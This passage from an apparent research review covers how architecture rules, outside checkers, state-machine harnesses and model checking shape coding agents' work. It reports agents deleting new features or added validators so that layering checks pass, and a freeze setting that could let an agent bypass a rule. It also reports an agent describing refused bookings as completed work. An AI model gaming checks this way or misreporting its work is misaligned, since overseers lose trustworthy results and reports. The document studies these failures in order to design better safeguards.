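Guidance raises *c*, so the overall pass rate falls if programs that follow the rules are harder to get right, which makes *p*₁ lower than *p*₀. If *p*₀ is 80%, *p*₁ is 70% and guidance raises *c* from 5% to 95%, the pass rate falls from 79.5% to 70.5%, about the same drop as the layered architecture caused in Dente and colleagues' experiment.

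The task tracker shows why *p*₁ can be lower. When someone comments on a task, the program should notify the person assigned to it. The comment service doesn't have that person's name, and the rules forbid it to call the task service. An agent could ignore the rules and get the name with one function call, but following them requires another solution. Canedo reports that every format led to some trouble here. In the best runs with diagrams, the router looked up the assignee and passed the name along, and the agent's code comments cited the ADRs.

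Security instructions can have the same effect. In many languages, the easiest way to write a calculator is to run the user's input as code, which gives the right answers but also lets an attacker run any command. When Vero and colleagues listed the vulnerabilities to avoid in each program, the share that passed the functional tests generally fell. A team would usually accept that, because more programs were both correct and secure.

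Guidance can also raise *p*₁ if it contains facts that the tests depend on, as the OpenAPI specifications probably did. A team can therefore expect a written decision to help an agent pass tests when the decision supplies information the agent would otherwise have to guess. A decision that adds work has to bring other benefits, such as making later changes easier.

### How far a prompt moves the structure

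*Conserved amount, negotiable placement* (Sagenschneider, 2026) reports an October 2026 experiment on later changes. Claude Opus 4.8 carried out 60 change requests, one after another, on a single function of a web service. Each request began a new session, so the agent knew of earlier work only from the code.

Sagenschneider ran the sequence on two versions of the same program. One was built with Spring, a common Java framework, where a business rule is usually added as extra lines in an existing method. The other was built with OfficeFloor, where a new rule is a separate function connected to a pipeline. The agent worked under five conditions, including one with no guidance on structure, one with a paragraph asking for well-structured code and one with the exact formula used to score the structure. With ten runs per combination, the experiment covered 6,000 changes.

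The instructions hardly affected the code's total complexity, but in the Spring version they strongly affected where that complexity ended up. Without guidance, a single file received 34% of all changes. With the formula in the prompt, that share fell to 12%. In the OfficeFloor version, the share was already 11% without guidance, and prompts barely changed it. Only a second agent that reviewed every change had much effect, raising the share to 15%.

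This experiment builds on *Architecture without Architects* (2026) by Konrad, Adam and colleagues. As Sagenschneider summarises it, coding agents make architectural decisions that nobody reviews as architecture, and rewording a prompt can produce a different structure for the same task. Konrad and colleagues call this "vibe architecting". Sagenschneider's results suggest that the risk depends on the framework. If the framework doesn't specify where new code goes, a small difference in the prompt can change dozens of later decisions.

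Better structure did not make the code more reliable. Over the last twelve requests, Spring programs written without guidance passed all the tests written so far 27% of the time. A paragraph asking for good structure lowered this to 11%, and the formula lowered it to 3%. For OfficeFloor, the paragraph lowered the rate from 33% to 5%. In every condition, the agents passed the new rule's tests at least 98% of the time, but they broke older rules. These averages are uncertain because most runs had pass rates either close to zero or far above it. In Spring, the number of runs that never passed all the tests during these requests rose from three out of ten without guidance to eight with the formula.

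Sagenschneider is affiliated with OfficeFloor, but the OfficeFloor version did worse than the Spring version on several measures. Changes to the Spring version were 15 cents cheaper and 48 seconds faster on average, and a new agent that read the finished code could identify slightly more of its rules. OfficeFloor's more evenly spread structure therefore had no measured benefit for cost, speed or ease of understanding within 60 changes, though it might help over a longer period. The experiment used only one program for each architecture, so it can't show whether other Spring projects would give similar results.

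### What an architecture decision record adds

None of these experiments isolates the effect of an ADR. Canedo put the reasons for the decisions in all five formats, including prose, so the "diagrams with ADRs" row doesn't show how having records compares with having none. The run without guidance left out both the rules and the reasons. Dente and colleagues gave agents requirements without reasons, and the context files that Gloaguen and colleagues tested mixed commands, overviews and conventions.

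Research on ADRs themselves has looked at whether models can write them. *Context Matters* (Gupta, Dhar and colleagues, 2026) used more than 4,500 records from 750 open-source repositories. It gave models the title of a project's next record and compared the text they generated with the human-written version. The match was much better when the models were also given earlier records, and the latest three to five were usually enough. However, a model that can write a plausible record might still not follow it when writing code.

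*Theory of Code Space* (Sapunov, 2026) also offers indirect evidence that agents would benefit from having the rules in writing. It had six models explore generated projects of about 30 files, each project with 15 or 16 hidden architectural rules, such as allowing access to a module only through a particular interface. Every rule left some evidence in the code, tests or documentation, and the prompt explained which kinds of rule to look for. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had an F1 score of 0.78, which combines the share of rules it found with the share of its reported rules that were real. The worst scored 0.13. These results are preliminary and come from single runs limited to 20 actions. A longer search might find more rules, but it could not find a rejected design that left no trace in the code.

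Canedo has published the specifications and the test rig, so a researcher could delete the three ADRs from one format, keep the rules and run the experiment again. Given how much Sonnet's scores varied, reliably detecting a difference of half a point would take about 33 runs per version. Even then, building the tracker from scratch is a weak test of the ADRs, because the agent has little reason to question the rules. A better test would be to ask the agent later for a change that is easiest to make by letting one service read another's data, since the agent would see why the data is kept separate only in the version with the ADRs.

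## Experiments with project rules enforced by an outside checker

A team can enforce an architectural rule with a program that checks each finished change and rejects violations, instead of relying on a prompt. Some rules take only a few lines of configuration, but others depend on what the code is for, so a model or a person has to judge whether a change follows them.

### From a sentence to an import graph

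Take the task tracker's rule that services must not import each other. A checker needs a list of the files that count as services and a parser that finds every import statement. From these it builds an import graph, in which each file is a node and an arrow runs from *a* to *b* if *a* imports *b*. The rule then becomes:

> For any two different services *s* and *t*, the graph contains no path from *s* to *t*.

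A path can run through other files. If the comment service imports a helper file and the helper imports the task service, neither service imports the other directly, but comments still depend on tasks. For a Python version of the tracker, Import Linter's *Independence* contract rules out both direct and indirect imports:

```
[importlinter:contract:services]
name = Services must not import each other
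type = independence
modules =
    tracker.users
    tracker.projects
    tracker.tasks
    tracker.comments
    tracker.notifications
```

If a server runs this check before each merge, the sentence becomes an enforced constraint. The constraint also affects the design of the event bus. If the bus imported the services it delivers events to, every service that imports the bus would indirectly import all the others, so the services have to register themselves with the bus instead.

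ArchUnit, a free library for Java, reads compiled code, so it sees method calls as well as imports. Its version of the rule fits on one line:

```java
slices().matching("..tracker.services.(*)..").should().notDependOnEachOther()
```

When a rule fails, the error message contains the text of the rule, the two methods involved and the line number. A programmer can also use `because` to attach a reason, such as the one in the ADR, and the reason becomes part of the rule's text. An agent that breaks the rule would then see the reason in the error message.

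Old projects often break a new rule hundreds of times. ArchUnit can "freeze" a rule by recording the existing violations and reporting only new ones. An agent could use this feature to bypass the rule, because one setting re-records all current violations and lets the check pass. A team has to prevent the agent from changing that setting or the record.

*Implementing the Spec Growth Engine* (2026) argues that a check of this kind must not use a model, because its value lies in being reproducible and in blocking bad changes. A reproducible answer can still be wrong. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) checked import rules from real context files, and in a sample of 40 rules that its checker found intact, 5 were actually broken. Canedo's checker also missed services that received a reference to another service at startup.

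*Harness engineering for coding agent users* points out that custom checks have also become easier to write because agents can write them. Codex wrote the linters for Lopopolo's team. The team used to spend every Friday cleaning up after its agents, until it wrote its preferences down as mechanical rules and had background agents search for deviations. It has not published violation counts from before and after the change.

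### Generating the checks from an instruction file

Sharma (2026), in *ContextCov*, automated the translation from prose to checks. The system works in six steps:

1. A parser turns the instruction file into a tree, so that an entry such as "Use pytest" keeps the headings above it, for example "Backend" and "Testing".
2. A model rewrites each entry as a rule that makes sense on its own, here a rule to use pytest for backend tests.
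3. The model sorts the rules into four groups: commands, code patterns, structure that a program can check, and design principles that need judgment.
4. For the first three groups, a coding agent writes a short Python check, tries it on the repository and revises it if it seems to raise false alarms. For the fourth, the agent writes instructions for a model that will act as judge.
5. Developers can read and edit the checks before they take effect.
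6. As the coding agent works, wrapper scripts intercept forbidden commands, and the other checks examine the changed code and the import graph. Each violation produces a message with the rule and the location, and the agent tries again.

The instruction file of VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, has rules in all four groups. It bans the command `npm run compile`, which a wrapper script can block, and has a rule about parentheses, which a search of the parsed code can check. It also describes the project's folders and forbids components from using another component's storage keys just to change that component. An import graph doesn't show which strings are storage keys or which component owns them, so ContextCov has a model check this last rule and issues only a warning.

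The folder rule shows how the translation can go wrong. The excerpt Sharma prints describes four subfolders of `workbench` but doesn't forbid others. The generated check allows only those four, although the paper mentions existing code in a fifth, `common`. The system is strict by design because developers can correct a false alarm but may never notice a missed violation. For example, it treats "Use pnpm" as a ban on three competing package managers everywhere.

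Sharma tested the system on 300 bug-fixing tasks from 12 Python projects, with GPT-5.2 as the coding model. The agent's prompt included the instruction file in every condition. In two conditions, the agent also received up to five rounds of feedback, from a second model acting as a critic in one and from ContextCov in the other.

| Condition | Patches without violations | Tasks solved | Mean time |
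|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction file only | 67.0% | 53.0% | 328 s |
| File and model critic | 50.3% | 52.3% | 461 s |
| File and ContextCov | 88.3% | 57.3% | 422 s |

The first column favours ContextCov, because its own checks decided what counted as a violation. People examined 384 of its alarms on existing code and judged 83% correct, so part of the gain may come from obeying rules that nobody wrote. The critic's 50.3% is also doubtful. The paper gives the same figures, 151 clean patches and 1.01 violations per patch, for the critic's own assessment of this work, so they may not come from ContextCov's checks. The projects had no instruction files of their own. A model generated them from contributor guides and settings.

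The number of solved tasks is better evidence, because it comes from the benchmark's tests. With ContextCov, the agent solved 22 tasks that it had failed with only the instruction file, and failed 9 that it had solved with the file alone. Extra attempts alone probably don't explain the improvement, since the critic's feedback also gave the agent extra attempts and brought no gain.

These results differ from those for layered architectures, where programs that followed the rules seemed harder to get right. With only the instruction file, 54.7% of the patches without violations solved their task, compared with 49.5% of the others. If nothing else changed, raising the share of patches without violations from 67.0% to 88.3% would increase the share of solved tasks by about one percentage point. The actual increase was 4.3 points. The rest may be due to chance, or the feedback may have helped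 in other ways. Most of the 788 checks concerned commands and code style, which seldom make a bug harder to fix. Only 158 concerned structure that a program can check.

### Decisions that need a judge

*Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) describes a constraint as a wish if no tool can enforce it. Many ADRs contain such constraints. For *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Architectural Decision Violations* (2026), Su, Bakhtin and colleagues collected 980 ADRs from 109 open-source projects and used four small open models to check whether the code follows each decision. For every decision, a search program picked the five pieces of code most similar to it. The model then labelled the decision as followed, violated or impossible to judge from code.

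Three researchers checked the answers for 305 decisions. The published rates imply that the code followed 179 decisions, violated 65, and was not enough on its own to judge the other 61, or one in five. Those 61 include decisions about cost or how a team works.

The models' accuracy ranged from 83% to 91%. The best, Marco-o1, reported 61 violations, of which 57 were real, and missed 8. It did less well on the 61 decisions that can't be checked from code, correctly answering that there was too little evidence for 42 of them. Llama 3.1 gave that answer for 56 of the 61, but also for 41 decisions that could be checked from the code.

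Some of the 65 violations may just be plans that nobody had carried out yet, because Su and colleagues also counted a decision as violated if the code contained no trace of it, and they treated decisions marked "proposed" as accepted. The researchers also saw the models' explanations while grading, which may have made them more likely to agree.

At least one model seems to have misjudged 92 of the 305 decisions. Of these 92, 39 concerned infrastructure and deployment, 24 stated general principles, and 16 concerned interactions between modules. The rest involved complicated conditions or circumstances outside the code. Su and colleagues classified only the misjudged decisions, so these numbers don't show which kind has the highest error rate. The models received only source code, so they may have lacked the configuration files needed to judge deployment decisions.

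All four models had fewer than 15 billion parameters. The most common cause of error was misreading a decision's logic, and a stronger model would probably do that less often. But more than a quarter of the errors occurred because the evidence wasn't in the prompt, and no model can find evidence it isn't given. A judge for the tracker would have the same problem, because one import anywhere in the code breaks the rule about services. A judge that sees five snippets can easily miss that import, while the import graph covers every file.

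A team can therefore have a program check import rules and a model check principles, with people reviewing the model's warnings. According to *Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents* (2026), SWE-Shield extracts design constraints from review comments and has a model judge each patch against them, separately from the functional tests.

### Repairs with and without a checker's findings

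Once a checker finds a violation, the agent still has to repair it. Laura Wynter tested how well agents do this in *Fixed or Deleted?* (November 2026), using copies of ten open-source projects in five languages. Wynter prepared 30 pull requests that each made a small change, usually a new feature. Five were correct, and the other 25 contained 31 planted defects, such as a data module that imports a web route, console output in service code, or a new command without its required test.

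Three Claude models worked on every pull request five times in each of two conditions. In the first, the agent had to review the change against the project's conventions and fix any problems. In the second, it had to fix the findings of CodeAssure, a commercial checker that showed where each violation was and what the repair should achieve, but gave no code. If findings remained, the agent got a second session. A run counted as a repair only if every planted defect was gone, the code compiled and the feature was still there.

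| Model | Repaired alone | Repaired with findings | Cost alone | Cost with findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 26% | 69% | $0.18 | $0.42 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 46% | 90% | $0.06 | $0.17 |
| Fable 5.1 | 45% | 93% | $0.91 | $1.73 |

With findings, Sonnet repaired twice as many runs as Fable did alone, at about a fifth of the cost.

The gain came mostly from rules that aren't visible in the code. Before the check for compile errors, each model working alone repaired at least 14 of 15 runs in which the defect was visible in the code, such as a renamed function with callers left behind. On architecture rules, Haiku repaired 5 of 45 runs alone and 35 with the checker's findings, Sonnet 19 and 41, and Fable 13 and 45. The overall gain was as large for Fable as for Haiku, so the findings supplied facts that the stronger model also lacked, besides making up for the weaker model's mistakes.

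The experiment also can't separate the benefit of a checker from the benefit of being given the rules. The checker already had each project's rules, including the types of rule that Wynter had planted, while the agents working alone mostly had to guess them. Four of the ten projects had instruction files that described some of the rules, but no condition gave the agents the full list as text.

Two further comparisons suggest that project-specific rules make a checker much more effective. Nine free analysis tools, run without such rules, found only 8 of the 31 defects. Reviews by GitHub Copilot in its default configuration didn't significantly improve repairs by the two models that received them.

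Wynter is affiliated with CodeAssure Labs, the company that develops and sells the checker. The outcome of every run is public, but other researchers must sign a confidentiality agreement to see the agents' edits. The agents had no compiler and could not run tests. Of 851 apparent repairs across all conditions, 50 did not compile. All 50 were in C++ or Rust, and an agent with ordinary tools would probably have caught many of the errors.

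An incomplete finding can make a weak model do worse. One pull request added a required parameter to a function but left four calls without it, and the checker reported only one of the four. Without the finding, Haiku repaired the defect in all five runs. With it, Haiku fixed only the reported call in four of five runs. Sonnet and Fable gave the parameter a default value, which fixed all four calls.

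On the five correct pull requests, agents working alone changed the code in 66 of 75 runs. Agents with the checker, which reported nothing to fix, never changed it. But the two groups had different instructions, and an agent told to fix a list of findings has nothing to do if the list is empty.

### Deleting the feature to clear the violation

Agents often removed a layering violation by deleting the new file that caused it, which also removed the feature. If runs were scored only on whether the defect was gone, Fable working alone would succeed in 80% of runs instead of 45%. The earlier invariant for the tracker had the same weakness as this scoring method, since a program that rejects every move satisfies it.

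CodeAssure therefore also reports when a file that the pull request added has disappeared. To measure the effect of this deletion check, Wynter repeated the runs with it turned off. The table shows in how many of 125 runs each model removed the feature:

| Model | Alone | Findings, deletion check off | Findings, deletion check on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 13 | 19 | 7 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 31 | 29 | 2 |
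| Fable 5.1 | 44 | 17 | 0 |

When given findings about rule violations, Fable deleted code less often, Sonnet only slightly less often, and Haiku more often. Turning on the deletion check raised the share of successful repairs from 54% to 69% for Haiku and from 70% to 90% for Sonnet. Fable's rise from 85% to 93% could be due to chance. Fable kept the files, but nine of its rewrites in one project did not compile. The check also made each change 13% to 42% more expensive, because rewriting code takes more work than deleting it.

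The check looks only for missing or emptied files, so agents could still pass it by deleting only part of a file. In 21 Python repairs across all conditions, the agent kept the file but deleted the validator (a function that rejects bad data) that the pull request had added to it. Those deletions satisfied the layering rule, and Wynter's team discovered them only by inspecting the edits afterwards.

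### The same design as text and as checks

*CodeSpec* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to separating a rule's content from its enforcement. Its agent first splits a feature request into requirements. For each requirement, it identifies a chain of functions that have to work together and cites evidence from the repository for every link. It then turns each chain into two sets of checks. The architecture checks test whether the functions exist, connect as planned and pass on the right data. The behaviour checks run the code and test its outputs, edge cases and changes of state. The agent edits the code until every check passes or it runs out of turns.

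In a second version, the agent kept the same chains as text. On tasks with instructions of 3,000 to 5,000 words, the version with checks passed 71.8% of the tests and the text version 43.8%. On tasks with shorter instructions, the two versions did about equally well. This fits the argument that agents overlook rules in long documents, because a failed check puts the missed requirement back into the prompt. But the comparison used only 30 tasks, and the 28-point gap comes from a subset of them, so a few tasks could account for much of it.

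Wang and colleagues also removed each set of checks in turn, on the same 30 tasks and with the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro:

| Checks | Tests passed | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.6% | $0.09 |
| Architecture only | 64.0% | $0.13 |
| Behaviour only | 66.6% | $0.16 |
| Both | 70.7% | $0.18 |

Each percentage has a standard error of five or six points, so even their order is uncertain. Architecture checks alone made little difference to the test results. Similarly, better structure didn't make the programs in Sagenschneider's experiment more reliable. On the full set of 200 tasks, CodeSpec passed 49.9% of the tests, compared with 46.1% for the best of the other agents, which plans its architecture in text.

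In CodeSpec, the same model writes the checks and the code, so if it misreads the request, both can contain the same mistake. Rules written by a project's maintainers don't have this weakness. *SpecGuardBench* (2026) had four coding agents build tests and checks from written specifications, and none produced a faithful set for more than 63% of the tasks.

In all three experiments, a program outside the model located the fault and the agent repaired it. The experiments differ in how they checked that the code still served its purpose. ContextCov relied on the benchmark's tests, which scored the work only after the agent had finished. CodeAssure warned the agent about missing files, and CodeSpec checked the feature's behaviour as the agent worked.

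The tracker also needs such a second check. Suppose the import graph shows that the comment service imports the task service to find out whom to notify. The agent can have the router pass the name along, as in Canedo's best runs with diagrams, or it can delete both the import and the notification. Either repair passes the import check, just as a valid proof of the wrong statement passes a proof checker, but only the first passes a test that posts a comment and looks for the notification.

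## State machines that limit an agent's steps or a program's behaviour

The task tracker's transition table limits what the program may do with a task. A team can also write a state machine for the agent itself that requires it to plan before editing and pass the tests before submitting. The two uses share a notation and people often confuse them, but they rule out different errors. Following every phase in order doesn't stop an agent from writing a tracker that reopens finished tasks, nor is it necessary for writing a correct one.

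### A machine for the agent's work

A machine of this kind has four parts:

- *S* is a finite set of states, here plan (where the agent starts), edit, test and submit (where it ends).
- *A*(*s*) is the set of actions open in state *s*. For example, the agent may change files only in edit.
- *E* is the set of permitted transitions, here plan → edit, edit → test, test → edit and test → submit.
- *g* gives each transition a guard, which is a condition on the record *h* of what the agent has done so far.

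The harness moves the agent from *s* to *s′* only if

> (*s*, *s′*) ∈ *E* and *g*(*s*, *s′*)(*h*) = true

Suppose the guard on test → submit requires every test to have passed since the last edit. An agent that is fixing the tracker might then produce this trace:

| State | The agent's request | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| plan | move to edit | yes, a plan exists |
| edit | move to submit | no, there is no transition from edit to submit |
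| edit | move to test | yes, the code compiles |
| test | run the tests | yes, and 11 of 12 pass |
| test | move to submit | no, a test has failed since the last edit |
| test | move to edit | yes |
| edit | correct the code and move to test | yes, the code compiles |
| test | run the tests | yes, and all 12 pass |
| test | move to submit | yes |

After each refusal, the agent stays in its current state. If the rule had only been advice in a context file, the agent would have decided for itself whether to go ahead with the two premature submissions.

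*StateM* (Qin, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes such a machine for Codex and Claude Code. Its guards vary in strength. A command that runs the tests gives independent evidence, while a checklist that the agent fills in records only the agent's own claim. If the agent tries to stop early, a hook sends it back with a list of unmet conditions. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) describes a guard that, if the agent wrote any files in a phase, keeps that phase open until a security scan is clean.

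### From StateFlow to current systems

The approach goes back to Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *StateFlow*. Their machine for database questions has six states: Init, Observe, Solve, Verify, Error and End. Each state has its own short instruction for the model, and the result of the last command usually selects the next state. A failed query leads to Error, for example, and a successful one to Verify, where the model judges its own answer. The comparison was with ReAct, in which the model works from one long prompt throughout. The table shows the share of 1,034 database tasks solved:

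| Method | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 50.7% | 60.2% |
| ReAct with a prompt that follows similar steps | 57.7% | 57.9% |
| StateFlow | 63.7% | 69.3% |

StateFlow also cut the cost by about three-quarters or more, mainly because its instructions had at most 400 tokens, compared with 2,043 in the ReAct prompt. Both models are now very old.

*SHERPA* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to the short HumanEval programming exercises. Its state machine has the model write tests, then a function, and has it try again if the function fails. Four of five models improved, by 3.25 percentage points on average, while GPT-4o fell from 91.3% to 90.2%. Across this and two other kinds of task, the machine helped in 12 of 15 comparisons, but in only three of the six involving the larger models of each family. The machine also gave the models extra attempts, which the direct prompt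 used for comparison did not, so the gain isn't due to the states alone.

*MarkovSim* (Lei, Chen and Zhang, 2026) uses a state machine to keep long engineering simulations manageable. The agent generates one step of a simulation, verifies it on a temporary copy, refines it if necessary and only then commits it. At each transition the harness rebuilds the prompt from files, so the prompt stays short however long the work takes. The system passed 16 of 18 runs, but that result alone doesn't show how much the state machine contributed.

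StateM has the best results with strong models. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 92.1% of attempts, compared with a published 83.1% without StateM. GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate rose from 84.9% to 95.3%, or to 93.3% if nine suspicious attempts count as failures. In one task, GPT-5.5 had to set up a web server that publishes whatever a user pushes to it. Without StateM, it could configure each part but failed all five attempts. StateM required it to push a change and fetch the resulting page before finishing, and it then succeeded in all five.

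However, Qin and colleagues developed the instructions and checks on the same benchmark, and they warn that the results don't isolate the effect of the state machine. The system also learned a scoring convention for a DNA task that the task description never mentions. With DeepSeek-V4 Flash, the unchanged set-up lowered the score from 82.7% to 82.0%, and further adaptation costing $37 raised it to 88.1%. On new business tasks with GPT-5.6 Luna, the average rose by only half a point, and results on code refactoring got worse.

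Controlling an agent's steps with a graph can also make it fail more often. *In-Context Prompting Obsoletes Agent Orchestration for Procedural Tasks* (Dennis, Diamond and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of having Claude Sonnet 4.5 handle simulated customer-service conversations. In the graph version, the model saw only the current step's instructions, and an extra model call chose the next step wherever the procedure branched. In the prompt version, the model had the whole procedure in its prompt and kept track of its own progress. The graph version failed in 24% of travel bookings, 9% of technical support cases and 17% of insurance claims, compared with 11.5%, 0.5% and 5% for the prompt version. A wrong choice early on, such as the wrong type of insurance claim, spoiled every later step.

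That graph had no guards that checked evidence, divided one job among many small prompts, and let a model choose the route, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of blocking a submission when the tests fail. StateM instead keeps one agent in charge of the work within and across states.

### The same task state as a checklist, a directive or a gate

Each of these comparisons changed several things at once. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (Zhang, Kweon and Han, September 2026) varied only how strongly a record of the work affects the agent. A simulated user gives the agent a project plan, such as the steps for choosing a supplier, and then asks for individual steps out of order over a 44-turn episode. A step can be pending, blocked by an unfinished prerequisite, done or cancelled. The agent must carry out each available step exactly once when asked, unless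 the user explicitly orders a repeat. To carry out a step, the agent writes a line with the step's code and a new order number, and a program checks the line. One mistake fails the whole episode.

The agent worked under four conditions:

- **Transcript:** the agent has only the plan and the conversation.
- **Checklist:** each turn also shows the correct status of every step.
- **Directive:** each turn includes an instruction for the current request, for example that the step is already done.
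- **Enforcement:** the agent gets the directive, and a gate rejects any booking that the recorded state forbids.

The table shows the share of episodes with 15-step plans that succeeded, based on 128 episodes per cell. "Reasoning" means the model could think before each reply.

| Condition | Qwen3.6-35B | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-235B with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 32% | 50% | 63% |
| Checklist | 36% | 59% | 88% |
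| Directive | 75% | 87% | 95% |
| Enforcement | 97% | 98% | 93% |

The weaker forms of influence work better with more capable models, while enforcement works about equally well across models. With reasoning, directives and enforcement no longer differ significantly. Even without reasoning, the gap between them for the larger model depends partly on scoring, because when the agent cites a code while refusing a request, the main score counts it as a booking.

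In one episode, the agent had already obtained an insurance certificate when the user mentioned it again with a new order number. The agent noted that the checklist marked the step as done, but booked it again. Writing the state down seems to influence a model more than reading it. Agents that kept their own status list did better than agents that read the accurate checklist. On the 15-step plans, Qwen3-235B succeeded 79% of the time with its own list and 59% with the checklist.

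Directives work only if the model follows them. On turns designed to provoke a mistake, Qwen3.6-35B followed 85% of directives, Qwen3-235B 95% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 100%. Enforcement doesn't rely on the model following directives, and even a trivial program that books every request scores 99% with the gate in place. But enforcement does depend on the recorded state being correct. When Zhang and colleagues corrupted the record about twice per episode, success fell from 98% to 41%.

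The gate also relies on a model to judge which step a request refers to. When another model reworded the requests, this judgment was still right about 98% of the time, but success fell from 100% to 78% with enforcement and from 92% to 58% with directives. Success in the transcript and checklist conditions did not change significantly.

Two outside benchmarks show when a gate helps. On airline customer service, it raised Qwen3-235B's success rate from 39% to 54%, because the model often broke rules that the gate could check. It made no difference to Qwen3.6-35B, which rarely broke them. On PM-Bench, where the agent has to recognise from free text when to act, the checklist matched or beat both gates. A gate that enforced a model's judgment about timing lowered Qwen3.6-35B's score from 63% to 55%. The gate refused about 22 choices per run, of which 17 were correct.

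None of these tasks involves programming, but the distinction between facts and judgments should carry over. Whether the tests have passed since the last edit is a fact, and a harness can record it from the test program's output, probably more reliably than a model can extract a project plan from prose. Deciding whether a plan is good enough or a feature is complete takes judgment, and a gate that enforces a wrong judgment blocks correct work. The gate should also report refusals at once. In one set of runs, the agent described 70 of 86 refused bookings as completed work, and an immediate notice eliminated the problem.

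The strongest models may not need a gate for simple rules. Using the transcript alone, DeepSeek V4 Pro with reasoning succeeded in 16 of 32 episodes when the plan didn't say that each step happens only once, and in all 32 when it did.

### Situations that the graph leaves out

A common objection to fixed graphs is that their designers can't anticipate every situation. In *AgentOrch* (2026), agents got 13.8% of workflows right when they had to fix the whole workflow in advance and 46.4% when they could decide step by step. The gap was 26 points for workflows with one or two calls and 38 points for those with six or more.

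Even careful designers can forbid moves that turn out to be necessary. *AutoResearch* (2026) describes a system that tracks whether evidence supports each claim in a research project. Its original state machine did not let a supported claim become unsupported or an outdated claim stop being outdated. Random testing produced legitimate operations that needed both moves, so the developers corrected the machine. In *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (2026), the rules did not provide for changes to the task list during a round of work. The agents in charge added numbered amendments anyway, and the developers approved them.

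The objection is much stronger against a graph that prescribes each action than against one that separates a few phases. In the plan–edit–test–submit machine, the agent can edit in any order and return from testing as often as it likes, so the designer only has to anticipate reasons to leave a phase. StateM adds a waiting state for work that depends on a person or an outside service, which gives the agent a permitted step when no other fits. It also lets agents add stricter checks during a run, though its designers say that weakening a check should require special permission.

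Recorded runs suggest that a small state machine can describe most of what an agent does. In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) built state machines from the runs in twelve datasets, including those of a coding agent that cycles through searching, editing and executing. Machines with 7 to 43 states could replay nearly every step of runs that weren't used to build them. The machines are small partly because the method creates one state for each kind of action, plus a starting state. The replay result is more informative, because it means that new runs rarely contained two consecutive actions that hadn't occurred in that order in earlier runs. But the machines include moves from failed runs, so a team would have to decide which moves to forbid.

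### Searching the program's states

When the state machine describes the program, a tool can search the machine for errors before anyone runs the code. Suppose the tracker moves to a server, and two browser windows, A and B, show the same task. To advance the task, a window reads the task's status from the database, looks up the next status in the transition table and writes it back. The other window can act between the read and the write.

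A state of this model consists of the task's history, which grows whenever the status changes, and the status that each window has read but not yet acted on. A model checker starts from the initial state and repeatedly adds every state that is one step away:

> *R*₀ = {initial state}
>
> *R*ₖ₊₁ = *R*ₖ ∪ { *t* : some *s* in *R*ₖ has a step to *t* }

It tests the invariant on each new state, here the rule that tasks only move forward. At distances of zero to five steps, it finds 1, 2, 2, 4, 4 and 4 new states, and the invariant holds in all 17. At six steps it fails:

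| Step | Event | Status in the database |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A reads "todo" | todo |
| 2 | B reads "todo" | todo |
| 3 | A writes "in-progress" | in-progress |
| 4 | A reads "in-progress" | in-progress |
| 5 | A writes "done" | done |
| 6 | B writes "in-progress" | in-progress |

No shorter trace can break the invariant, because the checker has examined every state within five steps. The transition table is correct and both windows checked it, but window B used an old status. The fix is to let a window write only if the database still holds the status that window read. With this fix, the checker finds only the same 17 states, which proves that the invariant holds for one task and two windows.

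TLA+ is a widely used language for such models, and TLC is its main model checker. Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues (2026) point out in *The internet discovers TLA+. Now what?* that TLA+ checks a model of the software, not the software itself, and that TLC explores only finite instances. A check with two windows would miss a fault that needs three. Larger instances quickly require much more computation, since ten windows and one task already allow up to 3¹¹ = 177,147 combinations of statuses.

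### Eisele's trial and the gap between model and code

In *Formal Verification for AI-Generated Java*, Eisele (2026) tried this on a shop with one item in stock and two customers. Stock must never become negative. A faulty version of the program checks that stock is positive and then subtracts one. If both customers pass the check before either subtraction, stock falls to −1. A coding agent wrote the Java program, the TLA+ model and a proof in Lean.

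The Lean proof showed that the arithmetic was correct, since subtracting one from a positive whole number never gives a negative result. TLC found the order of events that lets both customers reserve the last item. Eisele (2026) acknowledges in *Who Keeps the Spec Honest?* that neither result showed that the Java code matched its formal description. Eisele also built the faulty version on purpose, so the trial shows how the tools work but not how often they find unknown bugs.

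*An AI wrote its own TLA+ invariant* (2026) describes a bug in etcd, a database that many server clusters rely on. The AI tool received the code and four recorded runs but no rule to check, so it wrote its own invariant. After 55 states, the model checker TLC found a six-step trace that violated it. The recorded runs already contained the faulty behaviour, so the tool's contribution was recognising it as a fault.

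A team can check a model against the real program through trace validation, which means logging what the program does and checking whether the model permits each logged sequence. Antithesis' *Verifying formal models of Raft implementations* (2026) covers this method in a project on two libraries that keep copies of data consistent across servers. Trace validation can reveal a mismatch only in behaviour that occurred while the program was logging.

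Agents also have to write the specifications well. In *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?*, LLMs produced specifications that passed the TLC model checker only when the prompts led them through the work in stages. Newer LLMs seem much more capable. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 helped to find bugs in Anthropic's agent kit by formalising it.

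### Mistakes in state machines written by models

*RealEmbedBench* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 80 state machines from software for devices such as drones and 3D printers. The machines had about eight states and 14 transitions on average. From a written description, the five large general-purpose models drew diagrams that included 72% to 76% of the states and 56% to 69% of the transitions. Their code scored 0.37 to 0.44 out of 1 for similarity to the original program. Huang and colleagues conclude that models understand state machines better than they implement them, but a correct program can score badly if it is written differently from the original.

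Their analysis of 50 wrong answers is more useful. Some answers contained more than one kind of error:

| Error | Share of wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Calls to functions that the project doesn't have | 38% |
| A condition checked at the wrong point | 32% |
| Separate transitions merged or left out | 22% |
| Unnecessary extra states or layers | 14% |

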